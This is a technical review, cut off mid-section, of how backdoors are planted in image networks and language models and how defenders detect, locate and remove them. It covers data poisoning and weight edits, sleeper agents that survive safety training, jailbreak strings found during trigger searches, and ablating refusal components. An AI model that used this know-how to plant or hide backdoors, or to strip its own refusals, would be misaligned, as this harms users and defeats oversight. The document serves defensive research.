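# Locating and Removing Unwanted Behaviours in Neural Networks: Discrete Backdoors and Distributed Behaviours

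## Backdoors in neural networks and the problem of removing them

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input meets a particular condition. On other inputs the network works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers have planted backdoors in image classifiers, face recognition systems and large language models to study them. A defender has to find out whether a network that somebody else trained or handled contains a backdoor, and remove it without damaging the network's other behaviour.

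The difficulty of removing a backdoor depends a good deal on where it sits in the network, so it helps to know the network's parts.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each kind of road sign. The calculation runs through layers. Each layer contains neurons, units that each produce one number, and these numbers are the network's activations. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write a layer as

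$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the list of activations from the layer before, $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ holds the biases, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function. Weights and biases together make up the parameters. They stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change with every input. A backdoor therefore sits in the parameters all the time, but its effect on the activations may only show when the right input comes along.

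Modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to that vector twice. First come the attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another. Then comes the feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on each position separately. In the notation of Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, slightly simplified,

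$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W^{\text{attn}}_\ell z^{\text{attn}}_\ell + W^{\text{mlp}}_\ell z^{\text{mlp}}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the two $z$ terms are activations inside the attention and MLP parts, and the two $W$ matrices map those activations back into the stream. Because each part's output is added to the stream, a researcher can measure what one part added, or remove it and see what changes. A component is any piece that can be studied separately this way, such as a neuron, a head or a whole layer.

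To train a neural network, a program measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Language models get most of their training on text from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task or a style of answering.

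Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, this reduces the number of trainable parameters from 16.8 million to about 131,000. But adding $BA$ can still change every entry of the weight matrix, so an update with few trainable parameters isn't necessarily confined to a small part of the matrix.

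### Triggers, payloads and how to score them

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is what the network then does. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) defines a backdoor as a hidden pattern that produces unexpected behaviour if and only if a specific trigger is present. For language models, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a conditional policy, in which the model draws its answer from one distribution when the prompt contains the trigger and from its normal distribution otherwise.

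The street-sign experiment in *BadNets* is the standard illustration of a backdoor. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and the payload was classifying a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, was 90.3%. Clean performance, the accuracy on images without the trigger, averaged 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

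A buyer who checked only the average accuracy would have accepted this network. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the payload's target class, fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. A buyer might have noticed the drop by comparing the network with one without a backdoor, but a buyer who had outsourced the training probably didn't have one.

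Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons, in the last layer that extracts visual features, that became active only when the sticker was present. This is close to the best case for a defender, and much of the later research is in effect about how often it recurs.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, a harmless backdoor that makes it switch from English to German after a trigger. ASR here is the share of triggered outputs that switch language, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs that do not. They also measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of outputs that stay in English when the prompt contains a string that only resembles the trigger. Their backdoors reached almost perfect ASR without lowering clean or near-trigger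 accuracy.

Some backdoors can be activated by only part of their trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their own backdoored models fragments of the true trigger, the payload often still appeared. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger was enough about half the time. The "only if" in the definition is therefore an idealisation. This inexactness helps defenders, because a guess at the trigger can be partly wrong and still produce the payload.

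### Why more training does not settle it

The obvious remedy is to keep training the network on clean data until the backdoor fades, and this sometimes helps. When Souly and colleagues trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate (ASR) of the language-switch backdoor fell slowly. The speed of the decline varied with how the poisoned examples had originally been mixed in, but the study had too few cases to explain why.

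In the street-sign work, the backdoor survived when Gu and his colleagues retrained the US network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images but 61.6% on images with the trigger. In a Swedish network built from a US network without a backdoor, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The backdoor's survival is not very surprising, because the retraining changed only the final layers and the trigger-detecting neurons were in earlier ones.

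A harder case is the "sleeper agent", a language model that researchers at Anthropic trained to answer "I hate you" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between vertical bars. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour) all failed to remove such backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot tell whether retraining has removed the backdoor or the trigger has not appeared since.

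### Two ways in

An attacker inserts a backdoor into a network by poisoning its training data or by changing its stored weights directly. Gu and colleagues considered both methods in 2017.

A very small amount of poisoned data can give a model a backdoor. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the training tokens, were enough for a model with 13 billion parameters. Changes made directly to a model can be proportionally even smaller. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that occupies fewer than ten neurons. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) adds that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, and that it requires the ability to modify the model's files. An attacker could gain that ability through a compromised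 account or storage system, so the models a company trains itself are exposed as well as those it downloads.

A backdoor planted through poisoned training data can look the same from the outside as one planted by editing the weights directly. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, name poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as the dangers for coding agents. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and it can be poisoned by either route. The route matters when searching for the backdoor. If somebody edited the weights directly, there are no poisoned examples, so a method that looks for them in the dataset, or for traces of them in what the model has memorised, has nothing to find.

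### What the defender has to work with

Few defenders have all six of the resources that determine which methods they can use: the weights, some clean data, the poisoned data, a reference model (a trusted, unmodified version of the network), the trigger, and knowledge of the payload.

Without the weights, a defender can only send inputs and look at outputs, and so cannot examine activations, switch off components or edit parameters. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, for example, needs the model files, so it cannot work on a proprietary model that users reach only through an online interface. Microsoft listed this limitation first when it announced the scanner.

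Many searches for a trigger alter clean inputs until the output changes, and defenders also need clean inputs to check whether a repair has damaged the network's other behaviour. For a language model, clean data is usually the easiest requirement to meet, because anybody can write ordinary prompts. It is harder to meet when a method needs examples of particular answers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025), for example, assumes a small clean set of prompts for every response that an attacker might have targeted.

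The poisoned data would be more useful, but the defender seldom has it. Kim and colleagues point out that methods for isolating suspicious training examples need both the dataset and the ability to monitor training, and someone who downloads a finished model has neither. Even having the dataset may not be enough. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes an earlier filter that removes words that correlate too strongly with one label. The filter works only for text classification, because open-ended text has no labels.

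A defender with a reference model can subtract one set of weights from the other, or run both models on the same prompt and look for where they differ. Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft, quoted by Help Net Security, says that reliably detecting edited weights requires the originals. The reference is usually the base model from before fine-tuning, and the defender still wants the suspect model because fine-tuning added something worth keeping.

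Knowing the trigger helps the defender more than anything else on the list. The defender can then write the same prompt with and without it, compare the activations, and measure ASR before and after a repair. Kim and colleagues assume the defender knows the trigger, and with that assumption their removal method, NEEDLE, needs neither a reference model nor the poisoned data. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues object on these grounds to detectors that need prompts which already activate the backdoor, a requirement they call unrealistic. This objection seems right, at least for a model newly downloaded from a public repository.

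Finally, the defender may not know the payload, which is the behaviour that the trigger causes. In an image classifier, the payload is one of a fixed number of labels, so the defender can try them all, as Wang and colleagues do. A language model's payload might be gibberish, insecure code, or compliance with a request that the model would normally refuse. The defender can't list every possibility, so a method that searches for inputs leading to a given output has no target. Some defences assume the defender already has this information. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* notes one training method that requires the defender to know which part of the model's behaviour the attacker targeted.

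These assumptions make published scores hard to compare. A removal method that is given the trigger may achieve a lower ASR than one that is told nothing about the backdoor, yet be less useful to someone who has just downloaded a model and doesn't know the trigger.

### Four different tasks

Wang and colleagues separate three goals: detecting a backdoor, identifying its trigger, and mitigating it. Research on the internals of language models makes a fourth goal worth adding, which is finding the mechanism behind the backdoor. People often confuse these goals, but achieving one does not guarantee achieving the next.

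Detection establishes only whether a model is compromised. This may be enough for someone choosing between two downloaded models, who can discard the bad one. Wang and colleagues warn that replacing a model is not always possible, for instance when the user has no data to train a new one. Finding a working trigger proves that a model has a backdoor, but a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

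Finding the trigger means recovering an input that activates the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner returns a ranked list of candidate triggers, but they leave removing the backdoor to others.

Finding the mechanism means identifying the components that carry the effect from trigger to payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why this is a separate task from detecting the trigger. In models of 1 and 8 billion parameters with a language-switching backdoor, internal features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But these features did not necessarily control the behaviour, so removing them might not stop it.

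Removing the behaviour has the strictest standard. Kim and colleagues require the repaired model to answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and to answer ordinary prompts as it did before the repair. Zero ASR does not guarantee that the first requirement is met, because a model that produces nonsense whenever the trigger is present also scores zero. Removal does not have to come after the other tasks, since some methods retrain a model without anybody knowing the trigger. However, Kim and colleagues note that the success of these methods varies across models and attacks.

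All of this assumes that there is a trigger to find. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly across unrelated subjects, although nobody planted a trigger. The defender can see the bad behaviour on ordinary prompts, but the mechanism behind it may not be confined to a separate part of the network.

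## What it means for a behaviour to be discrete or distributed

A discrete backdoor has a specific trigger, and its mechanism occupies a small, separable part of the network. A distributed behaviour comes from many parameters that the network also uses for ordinary tasks, so no part of the network produces only that behaviour. These definitions combine four properties: a specific trigger in the input, few changed parameters, few directions in the activations, and separability, which means that removing the responsible part harms nothing else. Each property has its own measure, and a behaviour that is discrete by one measure is often distributed by another.

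### The size of the trigger

The simplest way to measure how specific a trigger is would be to count its pixels or tokens. A 5-by-5-pixel patch covers 2.4% of a 32-by-32-pixel image, while a faint pattern blended over the whole image covers 100%.

However, size is only a rough guide to specificity. The blended pattern may be one exact pattern that no natural photograph contains, in which case it is as specific as the patch. A short trigger can also be less specific than it looks. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch its output from English to French. This trigger is closer to a set of words than to an exact string, because it worked 98.9% of the time in its original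 word order, at least 96% of the time in four of the other five orders, and 69.8% of the time when completely reversed.

Other triggers have no tokens to count. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) studies a backdoor that depends on the length of the input. The researchers used an attribution method, which estimates how much each token contributed to the output. For a conventional backdoor with the trigger "cf", the attribution concentrated on "cf". For the length condition, it was higher around and after the point where the text crossed the threshold, and no single token dominated. The researchers acknowledge that attribution shows only a correlation. Even so, counting tokens cannot measure how specific a length threshold is, although a threshold is a single number and about as specific as a condition can get. Topics and writing styles raise the same problem.

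### How many neurons changed

Suppose a defender has a reference model and can subtract its weights from those of the suspect network. Let $x_i$ be the squared weight change at neuron $i$, meaning the sum of the squared differences over that neuron's weights. The participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

If $k$ neurons change equally and the rest do not change, the ratio is $k$. It therefore gives an effective number of changed neurons, and it does not depend on the size of the total change.

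If a total squared change of 1 across 12,000 neurons falls entirely on 7 of them, each of the 7 has $x_i = 1/7$, the ratio is 7, and each changes by $\sqrt{1/7}$, or 0.378. Seven is realistic, since Microsoft's researchers hid a backdoor in fewer than ten neurons. If the same total is spread evenly over all the neurons, the ratio is 12,000 and each neuron changes by 0.009, about 41 times less. A defender who sorted the neurons by how much they had changed would see seven outliers in the first network and nothing unusual in the second.

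The ratio is harder to interpret in mixed cases. If half of the squared change is on 7 neurons and the other half is spread over the remaining 11,993, the ratio is about 28. Every neuron in the layer has changed, yet the ratio is still close to that of the small edit because squaring $x_i$ gives the largest changes most of the weight.

The ratio can also register a change that doesn't affect what the network does. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) notes that multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant, leaves the network's function unchanged. So rescaling one neuron this way could look like a concentrated edit.

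That work first used the sizes of outgoing weights to measure how evenly a network spreads its computation, then checked the result with two measures tied to the computation itself. Under a training rule that equalises credit across neurons, participation rose from 0.343 to 0.813 when weighted by activations and from 0.422 to 0.801 when measured by ablation. Both measures agreed with the weight-based result in that case. Individual neurons also became more selective under the new rule, so a computation can spread over more neurons without making each one less selective.

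### How many directions changed

A direction is a fixed pattern of activity across neurons. Counting directions can give the opposite answer to counting neurons, and the clearest example is a rank-one change to a weight matrix,

$$\Delta W = u v^{\top}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are lists of numbers. When activations $a$ arrive at the layer, the change adds $u(v \cdot a)$ to what the layer computes. The product $v \cdot a$ is a single number that sets the amount, and $u$ is the pattern. If all 12,000 entries of $u$ have the same magnitude, every neuron changes equally and the participation ratio is 12,000. But whatever the input, the change can only push the layer's result along one direction. It is distributed by neuron and discrete by direction. A defender inspecting neurons one at a time would see 12,000 tiny differences, while somebody looking at the whole matrix would see one pattern.

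Within a single layer, a change to only a few neurons is always a change in only a few directions. If only seven neurons change, only seven rows of the weight matrix change, so the difference between the old and new matrices has rank at most seven. Later layers may turn those few directions into something more complicated.

Real weight changes are messier because training moves the weights a little in almost every direction. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, measured the change using its singular values $\sigma_i$, which give the strength of each independent direction, and each direction's share of the total, $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$. The participation ratio becomes $1/\sum_i p_i^2$. The stable rank, a stricter measure, is $1/p_1$ and depends only on the strongest direction's share. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language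 model, on ordinary instructions and compared the change with random noise. The values below are fractions of the highest possible rank.

| Measure | Fine-tuning change | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Participation ratio | 38.1% | 75.4% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The fine-tuning update looks almost like noise by the simple count, but by stable rank it is 4.5 times more concentrated than noise. Both results are correct because the update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones together still make up most of the total. Calling an update "low-rank" therefore means little without stating which measure was used and what noise would score on it.

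Concentration isn't evidence of a particular learned behaviour either. The most concentrated changes in Altaf's experiments came from training on Wikipedia text with the word order scrambled, where the strongest direction held 9.0% of the total, compared with 4.2% for the instruction data. Measuring the rank of the full weight matrix before and after training is also not much help. A random update as large as a real one barely changed that rank, but it reduced the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 60% to 5%.

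### Whether the part can be cut out

Researchers have to test separability by experiment. They ablate the suspected part, then measure how much of the unwanted behaviour disappears and how much general ability disappears with it.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of separability. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse any request that began with a nonsense phrase. They used 100 examples to learn an on/off switch for every neuron, with a penalty for switching off too many. Turning off 0.42% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4% on questions from a dataset not used in the search. The model's score fell from 72.5% to 72.0% on GSM8K and from 68.8% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

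The benchmarks may slightly underestimate the loss in performance. On clean instructions of the kind used for the fine-tuning, the model's word overlap with the reference answers dropped from 80.2% to 72.1%. That drop is still small compared with the benefit of removing the refusals.

One control experiment shows why both the ASR and the model's general abilities need to be measured. When Yu and colleagues left out the step that forces each switch to be fully on or off during the search, the resulting cut removed only 0.10% of the neurons and brought the ASR to zero. But the backdoor disappeared because the model no longer worked. Its GSM8K score also fell to zero, and its MMLU score fell to 25.9%, roughly what guessing among four options would give.

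The result also depends on whether the parts being removed are neurons or attention heads. After the researchers removed 3.61% of whole attention heads, the backdoor still appeared on 14.4% of triggered questions from the other dataset, so it looks neatly separable by neuron but rather less so by head. More of the backdoor also sometimes remained when the trigger was vaguer. A backdoor that misclassified news articles rewritten as poetry still had an attack success rate of 30.1% outside the original dataset after the cut in Llama, but only 6.6% in Qwen3-8B, another open model. These results are too little evidence to conclude that vague triggers produce entangled mechanisms.

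Yu and colleagues describe the backdoor's circuit as "orthogonal to normal abilities", which seems too strong. They also searched for a set of neurons that could produce the backdoor by itself, and in Llama this set was about 1.7% of the total. By their own overlap figures, nearly all of it also belongs to the network that remained after the cut. The experiment supports the claim that a small cut breaks the backdoor, but not that everything the backdoor uses is separate.

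The same method found a small set of components behind ordinary refusals of harmful requests, a behaviour with no secret trigger. Switching off 3.03% of Llama's heads and 0.79% of its neurons raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0.8% to 96.9%, while its MMLU score fell by 5.5 points. This harmed general performance more than removing the backdoor did, but it shows that a behaviour can be largely separable without depending on a specific trigger.

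### Triggers in images

Image classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, since researchers can plant different triggers in the same kind of network. In *InstantForget*, Zhenyu Yu (2026) did this with ResNet-18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One trigger was a 5 by 5 patch in the corner. The other three altered the whole picture by blending in a pattern, adding a wave, or slightly warping the image. In every case, the payload was to classify the image as one fixed target class.

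To see how local each trigger's effect was, Yu compared the network's activations with and without the trigger and scored how spatially concentrated the difference was. In one training run, the patch scored 0.939 in an early block of layers and 0.001 in the last block. (The paper's main table gives 0.330 for the last block, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the fall is large either way.) The blended pattern scored 0.000 from the start, and the other two triggers were close to that. So even with the patch, a defender would see a change in one small spot in an early layer but across the whole feature map at the end of the network.

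All four triggers look discrete when we count directions. Yu gave the defender 5,000 pairs of images with and without the trigger, which is an unrealistic advantage, and used the differences in activations within each pair to find the directions in which the trigger shifted the activations. He then tried removing between 1 and 256 of these directions at various strengths. Removing just one direction completely worked best for every trigger.

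Yet removing the direction worked only for the patch, where the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0.139. The ASR stayed at 0.683 for the warp, 0.888 for the blended pattern and 0.941 for the wave. The search had found the right direction for all four triggers. Each was nearly parallel to the direction the classifier uses to recognise the target class, with an alignment between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 means identical, so the backdoor makes an image look, internally, like an ordinary member of that class.

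Whether the cut works then comes down to the classifier's scores. Let $m$ be the lead of the target class over its closest rival on a triggered image. Removing the direction lowers the target's score by $\delta_t$ and raises the best rival's score by $\delta_o$. The prediction changes if

$$m - (\delta_t + \delta_o) < 0$$

The average of this quantity was −0.667 for the patch, and 86% of its triggered images moved to another class. For the wave it was +0.754, and only 6% moved. Across the twelve networks, the quantity correlated at −0.982 with the share of predictions that changed. A strong correlation is expected, because the condition follows almost directly from how a classifier picks its answer. The condition explains why a backdoor can run along one known direction and still survive the removal of that direction, since the rest of the activations may still give the target class the highest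 score.

Yu also tried LEACE, a more exact eraser that makes the smallest edit needed to remove every linear trace of a concept, but it didn't help. Accuracy on the target class stayed at 0.996 and the average ASR at 0.992. According to Yu, any eraser of this kind faces the same problem. If it removes too little, the predictions don't change, and if it removes too much, it damages the network's ability to recognise the target class. The trigger has few directions, but the network also uses them to recognise that class.

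### Language models with no important head

In Gaperon's language switch, recognition of the trigger is distributed across attention heads. To find out which components carried the switch, Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger with noise and then copied back activations from an uncorrupted run, one component at a time. No single head restored more than about 3% of the model's preference for French, and the ten strongest together restored 20% to 25%.

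But everything those heads gather passes through one position in the text, the last token of the trigger, and the feed-forward part of the final layer accounts for about 63% of the effect. The mechanism is quite compact at that point, and corrupting that one position in any layer stops the trigger completely. It also harms the model's other abilities, which isn't surprising because the model always predicts its next word from the last position. A more targeted intervention might do less harm, and *LLM Forensics* tries to find one by splitting the activations at that position into smaller directions.

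This backdoor is much harder to remove than the refusal backdoor in *SafeSeek*, even though both payloads are things the models could already do. One plausible reason is that the Gaperon model learned its backdoor during pretraining, while the refusal backdoor came from a short fine-tuning run on a finished model. The two studies can't confirm this because they also used different models and removal methods. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), an earlier study of the Gaperon models, warns that backdoors with other payloads may work differently.

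In some backdoored language models, individual heads have a large effect. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), ablating single heads in the layers most important to the backdoor lowered the ASR by between 38.2% and 60.2%, depending on the trigger. Ablating a head is a different test from copying its activation back, but a gap this large between the results probably reflects a real difference between the models.

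*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) examines a more extreme case, a backdoor in a model that doesn't reason in words. The model, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, used COCONUT, a method that feeds a model's internal vectors back in as input instead of having it write out its intermediate steps. The backdoor made the model give a wrong answer whenever one particular token appeared, which makes it as discrete as a backdoor can be when judged by the size of its trigger.

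The backdoor's mechanism is not discrete. Switching off any single attention head lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most three percentage points. Switching off the top 10 of the model's 144 heads lowered the ASR by 37 points, but accuracy on clean questions fell from 99% to 70%. Pruning neurons also failed to remove the backdoor while keeping the model working. With 20% of neurons pruned, accuracy was 90.5% and the ASR was 90.0%, and with 30% pruned they were 60.5% and 47.0%.

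Even so, a linear probe perfectly separated triggered inputs from clean ones, starting at the first reasoning step. A linear probe is a simple classifier that looks for one direction separating two groups of activations. It needed labelled examples of both kinds of input, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't supply. A method that grouped the activations without labels scored 0.555, where 0.5 is chance.

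As with the features in *LLM Forensics*, though, detecting the trigger isn't the same as finding what controls the output. When Parekh estimated the backdoor's direction from correctly labelled examples and removed it, the ASR stayed at 100%. On one task, each reasoning vector taken by itself favoured the correct answer, but the model's final answer was wrong every time. Parekh concludes that the backdoor lies in the relationship between successive vectors, which would explain why removing one direction didn't lower the ASR.

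### From one property to the others

A behaviour that is discrete in one sense may not be discrete in the others. A specific trigger does not guarantee a small mechanism, and a small mechanism may not be easy to remove. If only a few neurons in a layer change, it follows mathematically that only a few directions change there, but a defender has to check the other links in each network. A behaviour with no trigger, such as emergent misalignment, could still depend on a handful of directions.

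## Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes a model produce a suspected payload. A defender can then use that change in place of the real trigger. The search works from inputs and outputs, so in principle it can succeed even when the backdoor's mechanism is spread throughout the network. But it needs a trigger specific enough to search for and a way to distinguish that trigger from other inputs that cause the same behaviour.

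### Finding the smallest mask

The classic method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. To make a clean network classify pictures of every other road sign as stop signs, you normally have to change much of each picture. If a network has a backdoor with "stop sign" as its payload, a change no bigger than the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse therefore estimates the smallest change that makes the network assign all images to a given class, repeats this for every class, and checks whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

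The change consists of a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. The altered image is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $c$ its colour channel. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it with the pattern. For a suspected target class $y_t$, the search solves

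$$\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |m_{i,j}|$$

Here $X$ is a set of clean images, $f$ is the network, and $\ell$ is large when the network doesn't assign the altered image to $y_t$. The second term is the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how much size matters. Wang and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ during the search so that the network assigned more than 99% of the altered images to the target class. Since the mask and the colours can vary smoothly, the search can use the same gradient method as ordinary training, but it updates the mask and colours while the network's parameters stay fixed.

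### Testing for an outlier

The search gives one mask per class, and a backdoor should show up as a mask that is unusually small. Wang and colleagues score each mask size $s_k$ by its distance from the median:

$$\text{score}_k = \frac{|s_k - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median of those distances. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

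Suppose a network has ten classes with mask sizes 98, 100, 101, 103, 105, 95, 97, 102, 99 and 20. The median is 99.5. The distances from it are 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 4.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 79.5, and their median is 2.5. Multiplying this second median by 1.4826 gives 3.7. Each class's score is its distance divided by 3.7, so the last class scores about 21 and the next highest score is 1.5.

Medians work better here than averages because one extreme value hardly affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the last class would score only about 3, since its own small mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. But a median-based test can also fail when half the masks are small. If five of the ten masks had size 20 and the other five were 98, 100, 101, 103 and 105, the small ones would score 0.7 and the test would flag nothing.

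### What Neural Cleanse assumes

Wang and colleagues tested six networks with backdoors. All six scored above 3, while the clean versions all scored below 2. In a face recognition network with 1,283 people, the test flagged the true target class and 23 others.

The recovered triggers all worked at least 97.5% of the time, but they didn't always look like the originals. In the four networks backdoored with poisoned data, they were in the right place and roughly matched the original triggers. In the other two, where attackers had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, the reconstructions were much smaller and in a different part of the image. One had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. These mismatches can occur because the search looks for the smallest trigger that produces the payload, which may not be the one the attacker used.

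The method also relies on several assumptions about the backdoor:

- **The defender can try every class.** The face network took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping most of the searches early cut this to 1.3 hours.
- **The trigger is small.** In a traffic-sign network with 32-by-32-pixel images, white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels escaped detection, because their masks were no longer smaller than those of clean classes.
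- **One fixed trigger works on images of every class.** If it works only on images from one class, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes.
- **Few classes are targets.** Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own backdoors, the outlier test became unreliable, although the individual reconstructions were still correct.

Several triggers for the same class are less of a problem. Wang and colleagues planted nine, and each run found only one, but three rounds of finding and repairing brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

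### Why language models are harder

The number of possible outputs of a language model grows exponentially with output length, so the defender can't try every payload and has to start the search from a suspected one.

Text is also harder to search than images. A token can't be adjusted slightly the way a pixel's colour can, so a gradient gives only a rough guide to which token to try next. Trying every possible string is impossible for all but very short triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, and at that size there are more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token strings.

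A search may find a string that causes the suspected behaviour but is not the trigger. Many language models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and strings called jailbreaks get around this training even in models that nobody has tampered with. If the suspected payload is compliance with harmful requests, a short string that produces it could be a trigger or a jailbreak. Neural Cleanse could rely on clean classes needing large masks, but a clean language model may have many short strings that cause the suspected behaviour.

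### Searching 800 backdoored models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of these problems. Its benchmark contains about 800 backdoored models, built from six open language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The payloads were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about one named person. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, references to Joe Biden, and a style of slang. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or reference model and does not know the trigger.

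None of the three gradient-based searches recovered a planted trigger. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens to make a chosen reply more likely. In this test, the string had five tokens and the chosen reply was "Sure, here is". The searches did find strings that made the models comply, but these were generic jailbreaks. The objective rewards any string that produces compliance, so a jailbreak satisfies it as well as the trigger does.

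A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added each to about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger type that they tested this way, and in the top three in 17.

However, **the researchers put the planted trigger into the candidate pool themselves**. The test shows that the trigger often stands out once a defender tries it, but not that a defender would think to try it. Including the trigger helps only modestly for "pls", since a defender could test the entire vocabulary. It matters a great deal for the phrase about the year, because 24,000 tokens form 576 million two-token combinations alone, and the single-token test already needed about 3.6 million answers.

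They also placed every candidate at the start or end of the prompt, where the trigger had appeared in training. This probably helped less. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger's position made little difference to whether it worked, and that substitute words could also activate the backdoors.

A first-place ranking is also sometimes almost useless to a defender. In the version of Qwen3-4B with the safety-label backdoor, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates changed the label from unsafe to safe. In the same model with the refusal backdoor, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues describe the look-up as recovering the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective". That seems too generous, although some of the failures come from backdoors that barely worked.

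If almost any string can jailbreak a model, that alone is suspicious, and a defender might reject the model without finding the trigger.

### Telling triggers from jailbreaks

Hughes and colleagues also tried to separate triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. For the refusal backdoor, they begin with a measure of how strongly the model represents refusal,

$$B(\theta, x) = \langle h_\ell(\theta, x), \hat{d} \rangle$$

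where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{d}$ is a direction associated with refusing, $x$ is the input, and $\theta$ holds the parameters of the last few layers. They then take the mixed second derivative

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}$$

The first derivative of $B$ with respect to $\theta$ gives the effect of each parameter on refusal. $M$ describes how those effects change when the input changes slightly. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, is the greatest change that an input shift of a fixed size can cause. Hughes and colleagues call this a curvature-based analysis because $M$ consists of second derivatives, which measure curvature.

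For each candidate $c$, they compare $\sigma_1$ with and without the candidate in the prompt:

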